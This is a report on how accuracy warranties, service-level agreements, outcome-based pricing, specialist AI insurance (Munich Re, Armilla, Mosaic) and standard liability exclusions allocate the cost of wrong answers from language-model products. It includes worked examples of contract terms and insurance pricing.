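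Microsoft attached a different kind of condition when it extended its copyright commitment to companies building on its Azure OpenAI service in late 2023. It required them to put specified safeguards in place and to test their products for infringing output. A vendor can therefore make its promise depend on how carefully the deployer tests, though Microsoft did this for copyright and not for factual accuracy.

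### Why vendors cover infringement but not wrong answers

One possible reason is that the vendor chose the training data and built the filters that stop a model from reproducing it, and the deployer can inspect neither. The deployer controls more of the causes of wrong answers, such as an outdated refund policy, a badly written prompt, or a decision to use the model for something it does poorly.

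IPsoft, whose AI features rely partly on outside providers, behaves as this theory predicts. It disclaims accuracy and refuses to cover claims that the output infringes someone's rights. A deployer that buys from such a company may have no protection from its supplier against copyright claims and no direct contract with the company that made the model. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that pass Anthropic's accuracy warning on to customers almost word for word.

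But control can't be the whole explanation, because the vendor controls part of the error rate. Deployers can't retrain the model, and they may have little say over when the vendor replaces it. Vendors and customers share responsibility for copyright too, and vendors handle that by excluding claims that the customer caused. They could write an accuracy promise the same way, excluding errors that the model copied from the deployer's documents.

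Predictability is a better explanation. Copyright claims can be enormous. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. But the vendor has to defend its own training methods anyway, so defending its customers too adds relatively little, and it can reuse much of the same legal work.

The loss from a wrong answer depends on what the deployer does with it. A wrong figure may cost nothing in a draft but millions in a signed contract, and the vendor charges the same price for both. If a vendor had 1,000 business customers each paying $240,000 a year, and 80 of them lost $3 million each, compensating them would use up the vendor's revenue for the year. A faulty model update could easily affect that many customers at once.

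The third candidate is bargaining power. OpenAI's federal agreement is a fair test of it because few customers are as large as the US government. The agreement drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, adds exceptions to the liability cap, and promises a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service, but it keeps the accuracy disclaimer and the 12-month cap. Even the concessions are weak evidence of bargaining power, since US law generally prevents federal agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. The government may also never have asked for an accuracy promise.

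Buyers seem to have some power as a group. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google in offering customers protection against copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Vendors presumably feared losing business to rivals that already offered it. They could come to compete on accuracy promises in the same way, but a vendor would first have to find a promise whose cost it could estimate.

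### What service-level agreements measure

Many vendors do offer a service-level agreement, which sets a measurable target for how well the service runs and a remedy for missing it. Google (2026), for example, includes such agreements in its terms for UK public buyers. The target is usually availability, meaning the share of time the service is up or the share of requests that don't return a technical error. Some vendors also guarantee speed.

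A 99.9% availability target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the vendor misses the target, the customer typically gets a credit against its bill. For a deployer that pays $20,000 a month, a 10% credit would be worth $2,000, however much business it lost during the outage.

Under an availability guarantee, a wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success. A chatbot could misstate the refund policy in every conversation for a month and still have 100% availability. The vendor can promise availability more easily than accuracy because its servers record every failure to respond, and nobody has to judge whether the answer was true.

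### Vendors that tie payment to results

Some companies that sell finished customer-service products have gone further and charge by result. Intercom launched its Fin chatbot in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

This gives the vendor a stake in being useful, because it earns nothing when a frustrated customer asks for a human. But most doubtful cases count as resolved if the customer stops replying, and people who believe a wrong answer also stop replying. Jake Moffatt got a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, left the chat and bought his tickets, and a tribunal later held the airline liable for that answer. Under Intercom's rule, the conversation would probably have counted as resolved, and the airline would have owed $0.99 for it.

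Zendesk, a rival that introduced similar pricing in 2024, had a language model review conversations before counting them as resolved. A reviewing model can catch answers that ignore the question, but it can catch a false statement about refunds only if it has access to the correct policy. The vendor also supplies the reviewer and gets paid when the reviewer approves a conversation.

Payment by result can even raise the error rate. A vendor that earns nothing for "I don't know" has a reason to make its chatbot attempt more questions, including those it is likely to get wrong. A deployer can reduce this risk by having its own staff check a random sample of resolved conversations and requiring the vendor to refund a percentage of the bill equal to the error rate in the sample.

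More basically, refund guarantees return only the price paid, not the loss from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs the deployer $100, a $0.99 refund covers about 1% of that loss.

A negotiated warranty can cover more. Pieces Technologies' contractual guarantee of its hallucination rate is a rare public example, but a hospital could rely on it for protection only if the contract defined a severe error and set the compensation.

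### What a deployer recovers from a $3 million loss

Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $240,000 a year for a model that answers customers' questions about refunds. The model gives a million answers a year, and 3% of them are wrong. Each wrong answer costs the retailer $100 in compensation, for a total of $3 million a year.

The retailer first has to show that the vendor broke a promise. Under the standard terms it usually can't, because the vendor never promised accurate answers, so the retailer recovers nothing. If it can show that the vendor broke some other promise, such as that a feature would match its documentation, it can claim up to the cap of $240,000, or 8% of its loss. If the errors happened six months into the contract and the retailer had paid monthly, the cap would be $120,000.

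The retailer might argue that the vendor was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring repeated warnings about the same error. OpenAI's terms lift the cap for gross negligence. Anthropic's terms make no such exception, although their cap applies only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs those terms for most customers outside Europe, does not let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. Ordinary wrong answers are very unlikely to count as gross negligence or wilful injury.

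The result depends on which clauses the retailer negotiates. In this table, the warranty is a promise that no more than 1% of answers will be wrong.

| Contract | Most the retailer recovers |
|---|---|
| Standard terms, no other promise broken | $0 |
| Cap raised to $2 million, accuracy still disclaimed | $0 |
| 1% warranty, standard cap | $240,000 |
| 1% warranty, with a 10% refund of fees as the only remedy | $24,000 |
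| 1% warranty, cap raised to $2 million, compensation to customers counted as a direct loss | $2 million |

Raising the cap doesn't help the retailer unless the warranty gives it a claim against the vendor, and that claim isn't worth much without the higher cap. The contract also has to specify that compensation to customers is a direct loss, or the vendor will argue that the exclusion of indirect losses applies.

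Even under the best contract in the table, the retailer bears $1 million of its loss. By accepting a 1% error rate, the retailer agreed to pay for 10,000 wrong answers a year, and the warranty covers only the other 20,000.

The vendor might reasonably refuse these terms. If it estimated a 5% chance each year of paying the full $2 million, the promise would cost it an average of $100,000 a year, more than 40% of the fee. It could instead charge more, agree to a lower cap, or buy insurance to back the guarantee.

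### How to write an accuracy warranty

A promise that "the service will be 99% accurate" would probably start an argument instead of settling one. The contract has to define the error, the sample, the judge and the payment. For the invented retailer, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Wording that invites a dispute | More precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | "99% accurate" | At most 1% of answers contradict the retailer's published refund policy |
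| Declined answers | Not mentioned | Counted separately, and limited to 10% of questions |
| Excluded errors | "Errors caused by the customer" | Errors copied from the policy pages the retailer supplied |
| Test set | "Industry benchmarks" | 3,000 live answers drawn at random each quarter |
| Judge | "As determined by the vendor" | One reviewer from each side, with an agreed outsider to settle disagreements |
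| Breach | "If accuracy falls below target" | 40 or more errors in the sample |
| Remedy | "Service credits" | $100 for each estimated error above 1%, up to $2 million a year |

Without the limit on declined answers, the vendor could meet the 1% target by making the chatbot refuse every difficult question. Drawing the sample from live answers stops the vendor from tuning the model to a known test and also detects drift. If the vendor replaces the model mid-quarter, the retailer should be able to demand a new test immediately.

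The breach figure is 40 errors rather than 30 (1% of the sample) because a model with a true error rate of 1% would produce more than 30 errors almost half the time by chance, but would reach 40 less than 5% of the time. The higher figure protects the vendor from paying for bad luck, but it shifts some risk to the retailer. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% would produce fewer than 40 errors about one time in five, and the vendor would pay nothing for that quarter.

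The retailer could instead require the vendor to show that it has kept the promise. At the same confidence level, the vendor would pass only with 20 errors or fewer. A count of 21 to 39 errors is inconclusive, and the contract has to state who bears the loss in that case. One compromise is to draw a second sample of 3,000 answers and split the expense. At five minutes per answer, one reviewer would need 250 hours to grade each sample, so the warranty only makes sense for a product with a lot of money at stake.

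If the contract sets a fixed payment of $100 for each error above the limit, the retailer doesn't have to prove how much each error cost it. The sum should be an honest estimate of the loss, because many courts refuse to enforce a penalty. If the quarterly sample has an error rate of 3% and the chatbot gave 250,000 answers that quarter, it made an estimated 5,000 errors above the 1% limit, and the vendor owes $500,000.

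The warranty must also override the rest of the contract, so it should state that it applies despite the accuracy disclaimer, the general liability cap and any clause that makes credits the only remedy. In OpenAI's federal agreement, the safest place for the warranty is the order form, which takes priority over the service terms and the main agreement. Anthropic can update its standard terms with 30 days' notice, which is another reason to put the warranty in a document that both sides have signed and the vendor can't change alone.

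Public buyers in the EU can start from model contract clauses that a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to meet an appropriate level of accuracy, in line with the AI Act. However, the clauses leave liability to the main contract, so a buyer that adopts them unchanged still has to negotiate the liability cap and the remedy.

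## Munich Re and Armilla: insurance that pays when accuracy falls below a threshold

A vendor that guarantees a maximum error rate can buy insurance against having to pay out on the guarantee. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has sold this kind of insurance since 2018 as aiSure. Armilla, a Toronto startup, arranges policies at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, that cover companies when their AI causes losses to other people. Both mostly insure against more errors than expected, so someone else has to pay for the expected ones.

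### How aiSure works

Suppose a vendor sells a language model product that copies payment details from invoices into a customer's accounts, and wants to promise errors in at most 5% of documents. Michael Berger, who then headed Munich Re's AI insurance team, described how it structures such a guarantee in an interview for Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*. One of its underwriters, Prosiegel, in *Insuring AI*, lists the data it reviews. For the invoice product, the steps would be roughly these:

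1. The vendor and Munich Re choose a metric, such as the share of invoices with a wrong amount or account number, and agree where the guarantee applies. If it covers only printed invoices in English, a customer who feeds in handwritten German ones has no claim.
2. Munich Re reviews how the vendor collects and labels its data, trains and tests the model, and monitors and updates it.
3. It examines past performance, including stress tests and how the error rate varies over time and between kinds of document. An average of 4% could hide a rate of 15% on poor scans.
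4. It estimates a probability distribution for the future error rate, meaning how likely each possible rate is.
5. It uses the distribution to set the threshold. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
6. The vendor locks the model's outputs so that nobody can alter them later, and compares them with the correct answers as those become known.
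7. If the error rate exceeds the threshold, the insurance pays, and the payment grows with the size of the shortfall.

The fourth step is the hardest because the past error rate may not last. Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when suppliers start sending photographs of invoices instead of PDFs. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same input, for example if a new tax rule changes the amount a customer owes.

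### Pricing an accuracy guarantee

Suppose the customer processes 100,000 invoices a year, and the vendor owes it $20 for each error beyond 5%. An insurer assumes that the true error rate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chance that the rate exceeds 5% is then about 16%. When it does, the payment averages about $10,500, so the expected payment overall is about $1,700.

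The general formula is

expected payment = documents × payment per error × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))].

Here, s is the standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations between the expected rate and the threshold. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. In the example, z is 1, so the part in square brackets is 0.0833, and 100,000 × $20 × 0.01 × 0.0833 is about $1,700.

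If the standard deviation is two points instead of one, the expected payment rises to about $7,900. The insurer still expects a rate of 4%, but its greater uncertainty makes the guarantee nearly five times as expensive to cover.

The price reflects the insurer's uncertainty about the true error rate, because random variation around that rate adds almost nothing. If the insurer knew that the true rate was exactly 4%, it would expect 4,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 62. It would pay only if there were more than 5,000, which is 16 standard deviations above the expected number.

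Testing can reduce some of that uncertainty. A test of 100 documents leaves a standard deviation of roughly two points, and a test of 400 leaves roughly one. Checking the extra 300 documents would take 25 hours at five minutes each and cut the expected payment by about $6,200. More tests of the same kind can't remove the risk that next year's invoices will be different.

The threshold matters as much as the uncertainty. These are the expected payments for the same product:

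| Errors allowed before payment | Standard deviation of one point | Standard deviation of two points |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 4% | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 5% | $1,700 | $7,900 |
| 6% | $170 | $3,300 |

With a standard deviation of one point, a 6% guarantee costs a tenth as much to cover as a 5% guarantee, though it sounds only slightly weaker. A buyer offered an "insurance-backed guarantee" should therefore ask how far the threshold is from the usual error rate. A vendor could also guarantee no errors, but the insurer would then expect to pay for 4,000 of them and would have to charge for that. The vendor would mostly be paying its customers' compensation in advance, plus the insurer's costs.

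An actual premium would be higher than any of these figures, since the insurer has expenses and needs capital for bad years. With a standard deviation of two points, for example, there is a 1% chance of a payment above $73,000. The normal distribution is a crude assumption, because it gives the two-point case a 2% chance of a negative error rate, which is impossible, and may understate the risk of a sudden jump after a model update.

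The guarantee covers only a small part of the customer's loss. Suppose each error costs the customer $20. If the error rate is 4%, as expected, the customer loses $80,000 and receives nothing. If the rate rises to 7%, the customer loses $140,000 and the insurance pays $40,000.

### A vendor's guarantee and a deployer's own losses

Munich Re calls the cover in this example "Contractual Liabilities". It insures the vendor, and Munich Re funds the compensation the vendor promised its customers. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance*, an ordinary technology liability policy might not cover this compensation, because many such promises fall under its exclusion for liability a company takes on by contract.

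"Own Damages" covers a deployer's own financial losses when a model it built or bought underperforms, even if nobody sues the deployer. Munich Re's February 2024 white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a carmaker that uses AI for final quality checks and ships substandard cars because the error rate has risen above the agreed threshold.

Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* uses a different benchmark, human performance. A bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI models, and Munich Re covers the loss if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This addresses the bank's main worry, that it will be worse off than before. The benchmark may be hard to apply, though, and is harder to check than an agreed error rate, because someone has to decide how a human would have valued each house the AI overvalued.

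A third type of aiSure cover is for lawsuits, such as claims that a model discriminated against applicants or copied a protected image.

In February 2026, Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic launched a version of the vendor cover with limits of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, as reported by Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Mosaic sells and underwrites it, and Munich Re supplies the technical expertise. The threshold is different for each risk. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave three examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*:

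- a valuation model that comes within 10% of the final sale price
- a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects
- a fraud detection tool that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions

Mosaic writes the threshold into the policy, a structure Mixides describes as "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays a set amount when a measurement such as wind speed crosses a specified level, regardless of how much the buyer lost. Mosaic's cover has a similar trigger, but according to Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, it is indemnity-based, so the payment depends on what the vendor owes its customers.

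Mosaic requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic. A fraud detector may have years of such data, but a new chatbot usually has none. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot can also make the data collected with the old model useless.

### From battery predictions to language models

Most of the public examples of aiSure are prediction tools. TWAICE, a German company, estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries without removing them for testing. Berger told Carrier Management (2022) that TWAICE's customers received eight times what they had paid if an estimate was off by more than 2%. The current customers listed on Munich Re's *aiSure* page include companies that predict fraud, loan defaults, malware attacks and the value of luxury goods used as collateral.

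Errors in these tools are relatively easy to establish, because an engineer can test the battery and a borrower either repays or doesn't. The closest example on the page to a language model product is Sustaind, which tracks legal requirements in more than 120 countries, but Munich Re doesn't say what type of model it uses. Berger also told Emerj about a client whose model sorted harmful social media posts for human moderators but didn't write answers. If the model underperformed, the guarantee paid for the extra moderation work.

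Munich Re says in its white paper that it first insured a language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and gives no details. The company argues that it can insure hallucination in much the same way as other errors, and Berger told Computer Weekly that the type of risk was familiar. But Munich Re also concedes in the white paper that generated text is harder to assess, because there may be no single correct answer and nobody may notice a hallucination until later.

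It therefore sets stricter conditions for generative AI. The test must cover a single specified task, since a model may do well on one task and badly on another. The developer must restrict the questions or documents that the product accepts, and clearly define hallucination, false information and harmful content. The tests must cover the whole range of inputs or at least a representative sample. If the data are too sensitive for that, as they may be in medicine or law, continuous testing with human feedback can replace these tests. The insurance pays only if damage occurs and the model has missed the agreed threshold.

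These conditions suit the invoice product quite well. They suit a general office assistant badly, because employees can ask it to do almost anything.

Many products also depend on a model that another company can change. Munich Re requires their developers to meet higher standards of monitoring, and the white paper gives three ways to adjust the policy if the underlying model gets worse. Suppose an update raises the invoice product's expected error rate from 4% to 5%, with the standard deviation still one point. The expected payment rises from $1,700 to $8,000. Munich Re could:

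- charge a higher premium to match
- raise the threshold from 5% to 6%, which returns the expected payment to $1,700
- pause the guarantee or the policy

The options are reasonable for an insurer that can't control the update, but they weaken the protection when the vendor most needs it. If Munich Re raises the insured threshold to 6% and the vendor's contract still promises 5%, the vendor has to pay for the errors in between, up to $20,000 a year. If the contract changes to match, the customer bears that cost. A vendor should make sure its promise to customers and its insurance can only change together.

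### Armilla's policy at Lloyd's

Armilla is a managing general agent, which means it designs and sells policies for insurers that carry the risk. According to Lloyd's profile, *Armilla AI*, the company joined a Lloyd's startup programme in 2023 and developed two products there, a warranty on an AI product and liability insurance.

Armilla's *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), a sample term sheet, covers the buyer of a model for a year against the model missing the performance and fairness metrics in Armilla's assessment. The limit is the annual cost of the model. For the retailer in the previous section, that would equal the vendor's standard liability cap, or 8% of the retailer's loss. There is no deductible (the first part of a loss, which the insured pays). Before claiming, the buyer must notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem.

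The liability policy followed in spring 2025, with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer as lead. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it was first available to US companies, for claims anywhere in the world, and covered hallucinations, drift and other deviations from expected behaviour. The policy pays damages and legal fees when a customer or other third party brings a claim.

The 2025 policy covered a mistake only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla republished. Armilla's example was a chatbot that used to give correct information 95% of the time but now did so only 85% of the time. Wallens (2025), in *AI hallucinations cover launched in first wave of new insurance products*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that the policies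 cover some AI errors but "by no means all".

| Cover | Who is insured | What triggers payment | What the insurer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure, Contractual Liabilities | Vendor | Product misses the guaranteed metric | Compensation the vendor promised |
| aiSure, Own Damages | Deployer | Deployer's model underperforms | Deployer's own financial loss |
| Armilla warranty (2024) | Buyer of the model | Product misses the assessed metrics | Up to a year's cost of the model |
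| Armilla liability policy (2025) | Company facing a claim | A claim, and performance below expectations | Damages and legal fees |

Armilla has little claims history, but its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says it can price the risk by testing the model and projecting how likely it is to fail (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). This is convincing for a guarantee like the invoice vendor's, where each extra error costs exactly $20. It is less convincing for liability insurance, because testing can estimate how often a chatbot will be wrong but not how many customers will sue or what a court will award them.

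### Air Canada's chatbot under the 2025 policy

Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss from the refund that the airline's chatbot wrongly promised, if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected. Air Canada would therefore have needed an accuracy figure from before the policy began and another from around the time of the conversation. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

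Suppose the insurer had expected 95% of the chatbot's answers to be correct. If the rate was still 95%, the wrong answer was one of the expected 5%, and Air Canada would have paid for it. If the rate had fallen to 85%, the policy could have covered the claim. But 5 of every 15 wrong answers would have been expected, and nobody could tell whether this answer was one of them. An insurer could pay for all 15, or argue that it owes only for the extra 10. Which of these applies would depend on the policy wording, and it isn't clear from Armilla's public descriptions.

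A chatbot that was right only 85% of the time from the start would give customers as many wrong answers as one whose accuracy fell to 85%, but there would be no drop to claim for. Armilla's insurers might not cover it. Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times that his company would refuse systems it considered too prone to breaking down.

An overall accuracy rate can also hide the kind of error that leads to lawsuits. Suppose 0.5% of customers ask about bereavement refunds, and the chatbot starts giving all of them the wrong answer. Its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to about 94.5%, which may not count as a drop in performance. A deployer worried about refund promises would do better with a separate metric for answers about refunds.

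The award in this case was probably too small for any business liability policy to matter. Insurance would have been useful if hundreds of customers had received the same answer and sued together.

Armilla's cover may have become broader since then. In January 2026 it moved to what it calls an "all risks" policy, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation. Armilla (2026) lists the insured causes of financial loss to others as "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance", so the policy could cover a hallucination without a drop in accuracy. The company's current page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, leaves this unclear. In one example, a purchasing agent falls below a "Model Metric" for order accuracy before the cover applies. In another, a retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy and customers bring a class action, with no mention of a metric. The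 page also gives a limit of $5 million per model and states that cover depends on the wording of the issued policy.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. It found that Munich Re's public materials often emphasise performance and drift, while Armilla's emphasise hallucination and broader liability. The paper counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. It cautions that this gives an upper bound on coverage, because the contract may be narrower.

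### Disputes over measurement and gaming

Small mistakes by the reviewers who check the outputs can be expensive. Suppose the invoice product's true error rate is 4%, but reviewers also wrongly mark 2% of the correct invoices as errors. The measured rate is then 5.9%, and the insurer owes about $18,400 even though the product met the guaranteed accuracy. If the true rate is 6% and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the measured rate is 4.8% and the customer gets nothing. Disputes over measured error rates are less common in fraud detection because banks eventually learn which payments were fraudulent. With generated text, the parties may disagree about whether an answer was wrong even when they have all the facts.

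People may also distort the measurement on purpose. Berger's main safeguard is to make the payment depend on the size of the shortfall. If the invoice guarantee paid a flat $50,000 as soon as errors exceeded 5%, a single disputed invoice could decide whether the vendor owed the full amount. If the vendor instead owes $20 for each error above the threshold, that invoice changes the payment by only $20. The customer still gains $20 for each extra error it reports, so the payment per error shouldn't exceed what an error costs.

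Locking the model's outputs stops anyone from changing them once the correct answers are known, but a vendor could still make the product reject difficult invoices. The guarantee therefore also needs a limit on rejections, like the limit on declined answers in the retailer's warranty.

Insurance also weakens the vendor's incentive to fix a bad product. If the error rate reaches 7%, bringing it back to 5% would save the insurer $40,000 but save the vendor nothing in compensation until the premium rises at renewal. Economists call this moral hazard. A deductible would make the vendor share the cost, and the repair period in Armilla's sample warranty at least gives the vendor a chance to fix the product before anyone is paid.

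A related problem is adverse selection: the vendors most eager to buy cover are those that know their products are worse than they look. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis by a Washington think tank, argues that most insurers can't price either problem because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. Munich Re and Armilla address this with technical reviews, but each product needs its own, which is affordable for a large contract but probably not for a small company's chatbot.

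### Who buys the cover

aiSure found few takers at first, and Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021, as Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reported. The named customers are mostly vendors, and many of them seem to buy the insurance to help sell their products. Munich Re advertises that a guarantee can replace a long trial period, and the chief executive of Private AI, which removes personal details from data, credits Armilla's warranty with speeding up talks with large companies. The guarantee should be especially valuable from a startup, which might not have the money to honour it alone.

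Munich Re and Armilla both list MKIII, which sells a loan decision model to credit unions, as a customer on their websites. Armilla describes a warranty that compensates for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below thresholds Armilla has checked. The overlap suggests that the market is still small, and CSIS calls specialist AI cover "boutique", with limits of at most $25–50 million per insured. Deployers of language models are harder to find among the named customers. In a testimonial, the telecoms company TELUS praises Armilla's evaluation of its generative AI support tool but doesn't mention insurance.

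Neither Munich Re nor Armilla appears to have publicly reported a paid claim on a language model product. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the type of cover Munich Re has sold since 2018 has claims experience, but he didn't name a claim or an amount. Armilla's examples of how its policy applies are illustrative scenarios. A deployer considering either product therefore can't yet check how the insurer handles disputes over whether an answer was wrong.

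## Standard liability policies: the exclusions for generative AI

Few deployers have a specialist policy like Munich Re's or Armilla's. If a customer sues over a wrong answer, most deployers rely on ordinary business insurance, which often doesn't mention AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage.

### What a policy pays when it doesn't mention AI

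A silent policy treats a chatbot's mistake like any other mistake, so what it pays depends on the kind of harm:

| Policy | What it usually pays for | AI failure it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, defamation and some advertising claims | A chatbot gives unsafe advice and a customer is hurt |
| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from mistakes in a service | An accountant's AI tool gives a client the wrong tax deadline |
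| Cyber | Data breaches and hacking | A chatbot reveals one customer's details to another |

Some errors fall outside all three. Jake Moffatt lost money because of Air Canada's chatbot, but he suffered no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid. A professional liability policy might have, if it counted answering customers' questions as an insured service.

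*The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, lists arguments insurers can use to contest a claim even when a policy has no AI exclusion. They can argue that the injury was not an accident because the company deployed the AI on purpose, that a general liability policy excludes professional services, or that a cyber policy covers attacks but not hallucinations. A company with several types of policy could therefore be refused coverage under each one.

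Insurers dislike silent cover because they never priced it. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Insurers also often don't know which customers use AI. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

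Insurers have made similar exclusions before. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that, about twenty years ago, insurers realised they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies without ever having priced that risk. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

### The three standard forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording on which most US insurers build their general liability policies. Insurers asked Verisk for a way to deal with generative AI, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an insurance agents' association's account. ISO responded with three forms, and each insurer can choose whether to attach one to a policy:

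| Form | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Unsafe advice, or a false accusation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A false accusation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and finished work | An AI-written manual that leads to an injury |

All three forms define generative AI as a system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including written text, pictures, sound, video and computer code (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The definition depends on the kind of system, regardless of how it fails. The forms include nothing about error rates or testing, and no exception for output that a person has checked. The exclusion can apply even when the system's answer is correct, since a customer could misread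 it and hurt herself.

PropertyCasualty360 explains that ISO's policies were not written with generative AI risks in mind, but that adding an exclusion form will generally reduce coverage. The second point could help companies with older policies. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the law firm blog Policyholder Pulse, suggests arguing that insurers wouldn't have needed a new exclusion in 2026 if their 2023 policies had already excluded AI.

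### How far "arising out of" reaches

Each form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, even if AI is not the only cause. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use may trigger the exclusion, and that it makes no difference whether the company built or bought the tool.

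Courts may read the exclusions more narrowly. Policyholder Pulse points out that courts generally interpret exclusions against the insurer, and that some have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If any part of a lawsuit might fall within the policy, the insurer generally has to defend all of it. Courts also resist exclusions that would eliminate the cover a customer has paid for. This argument against the exclusions should get stronger as companies use AI in more of their work, because almost any claim would then have some connection to AI.

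These arguments are much stronger for the contractor than for a company whose chatbot gave the harmful advice. AI is the obvious cause of the chatbot company's loss, and its policy still covers accidents such as a customer slipping on a wet floor.

### Broader wordings from individual insurers

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability policies and for policies that protect directors and the managers of benefit plans. It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it might apply even if a customer only mistakenly believed she was talking to a chatbot. Big "I" quotes a version that applies to use "by any person or entity", which would include use by a supplier. The exclusion also applies to a company's statements about AI, so it could remove cover for a lawsuit over an advertised error rate like the one Pieces Technologies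 published.

Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or other output. Reuters (2025) observed that even a statistical model might qualify. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI and names ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. But it excludes claims "in any way involving" such tools, which sounds even broader than "arising out of".

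An exclusion like Berkley's matters more to many deployers than ISO's forms, because a wrong answer usually costs someone money without injuring them. Professional liability insurance is the policy most likely to cover that loss.

### Filings, approvals and sublimits

In most of the US, insurers file new wording with state regulators before using it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. One insurer that files in 40 states can create 40 records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. CSIS puts that number at more than 60 for 2026. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among those that had filed by April.

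Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to an April report by the news site The Information, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most (PYMNTS, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

None of these figures measures how many customers have lost cover, despite the headline about "thousands of CGL policies". AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in the article, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back because they fear losing customers, or will charge extra to cover AI instead.

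Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). At least one insurer, CFC, had added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June.

Some insurers cover AI but set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. In the May 2025 Financial Times article that Armilla republished, Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, gave the example of a policy that pays up to $5 million overall but only $25,000 for AI. Those figures are an illustration, not a market average, but they show why a deployer should check how much a policy pays for AI losses as well as whether it covers them.

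### One injury under three policies

Suppose a customer asks a hardware retailer's chatbot whether she can use bleach and a limescale remover together, and it says yes. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages her lungs, and she sues. The retailer owes her $300,000 and spends $100,000 on lawyers.

Its general liability policy has a $5 million limit and a $50,000 deductible on damages. We assume that any sublimit covers damages and legal costs together and applies after the deductible.

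| Policy | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, and the insurer accepts the claim | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| $25,000 sublimit for AI | $25,000 | $375,000 |
| CG 40 47 exclusion | $0 | $400,000 |

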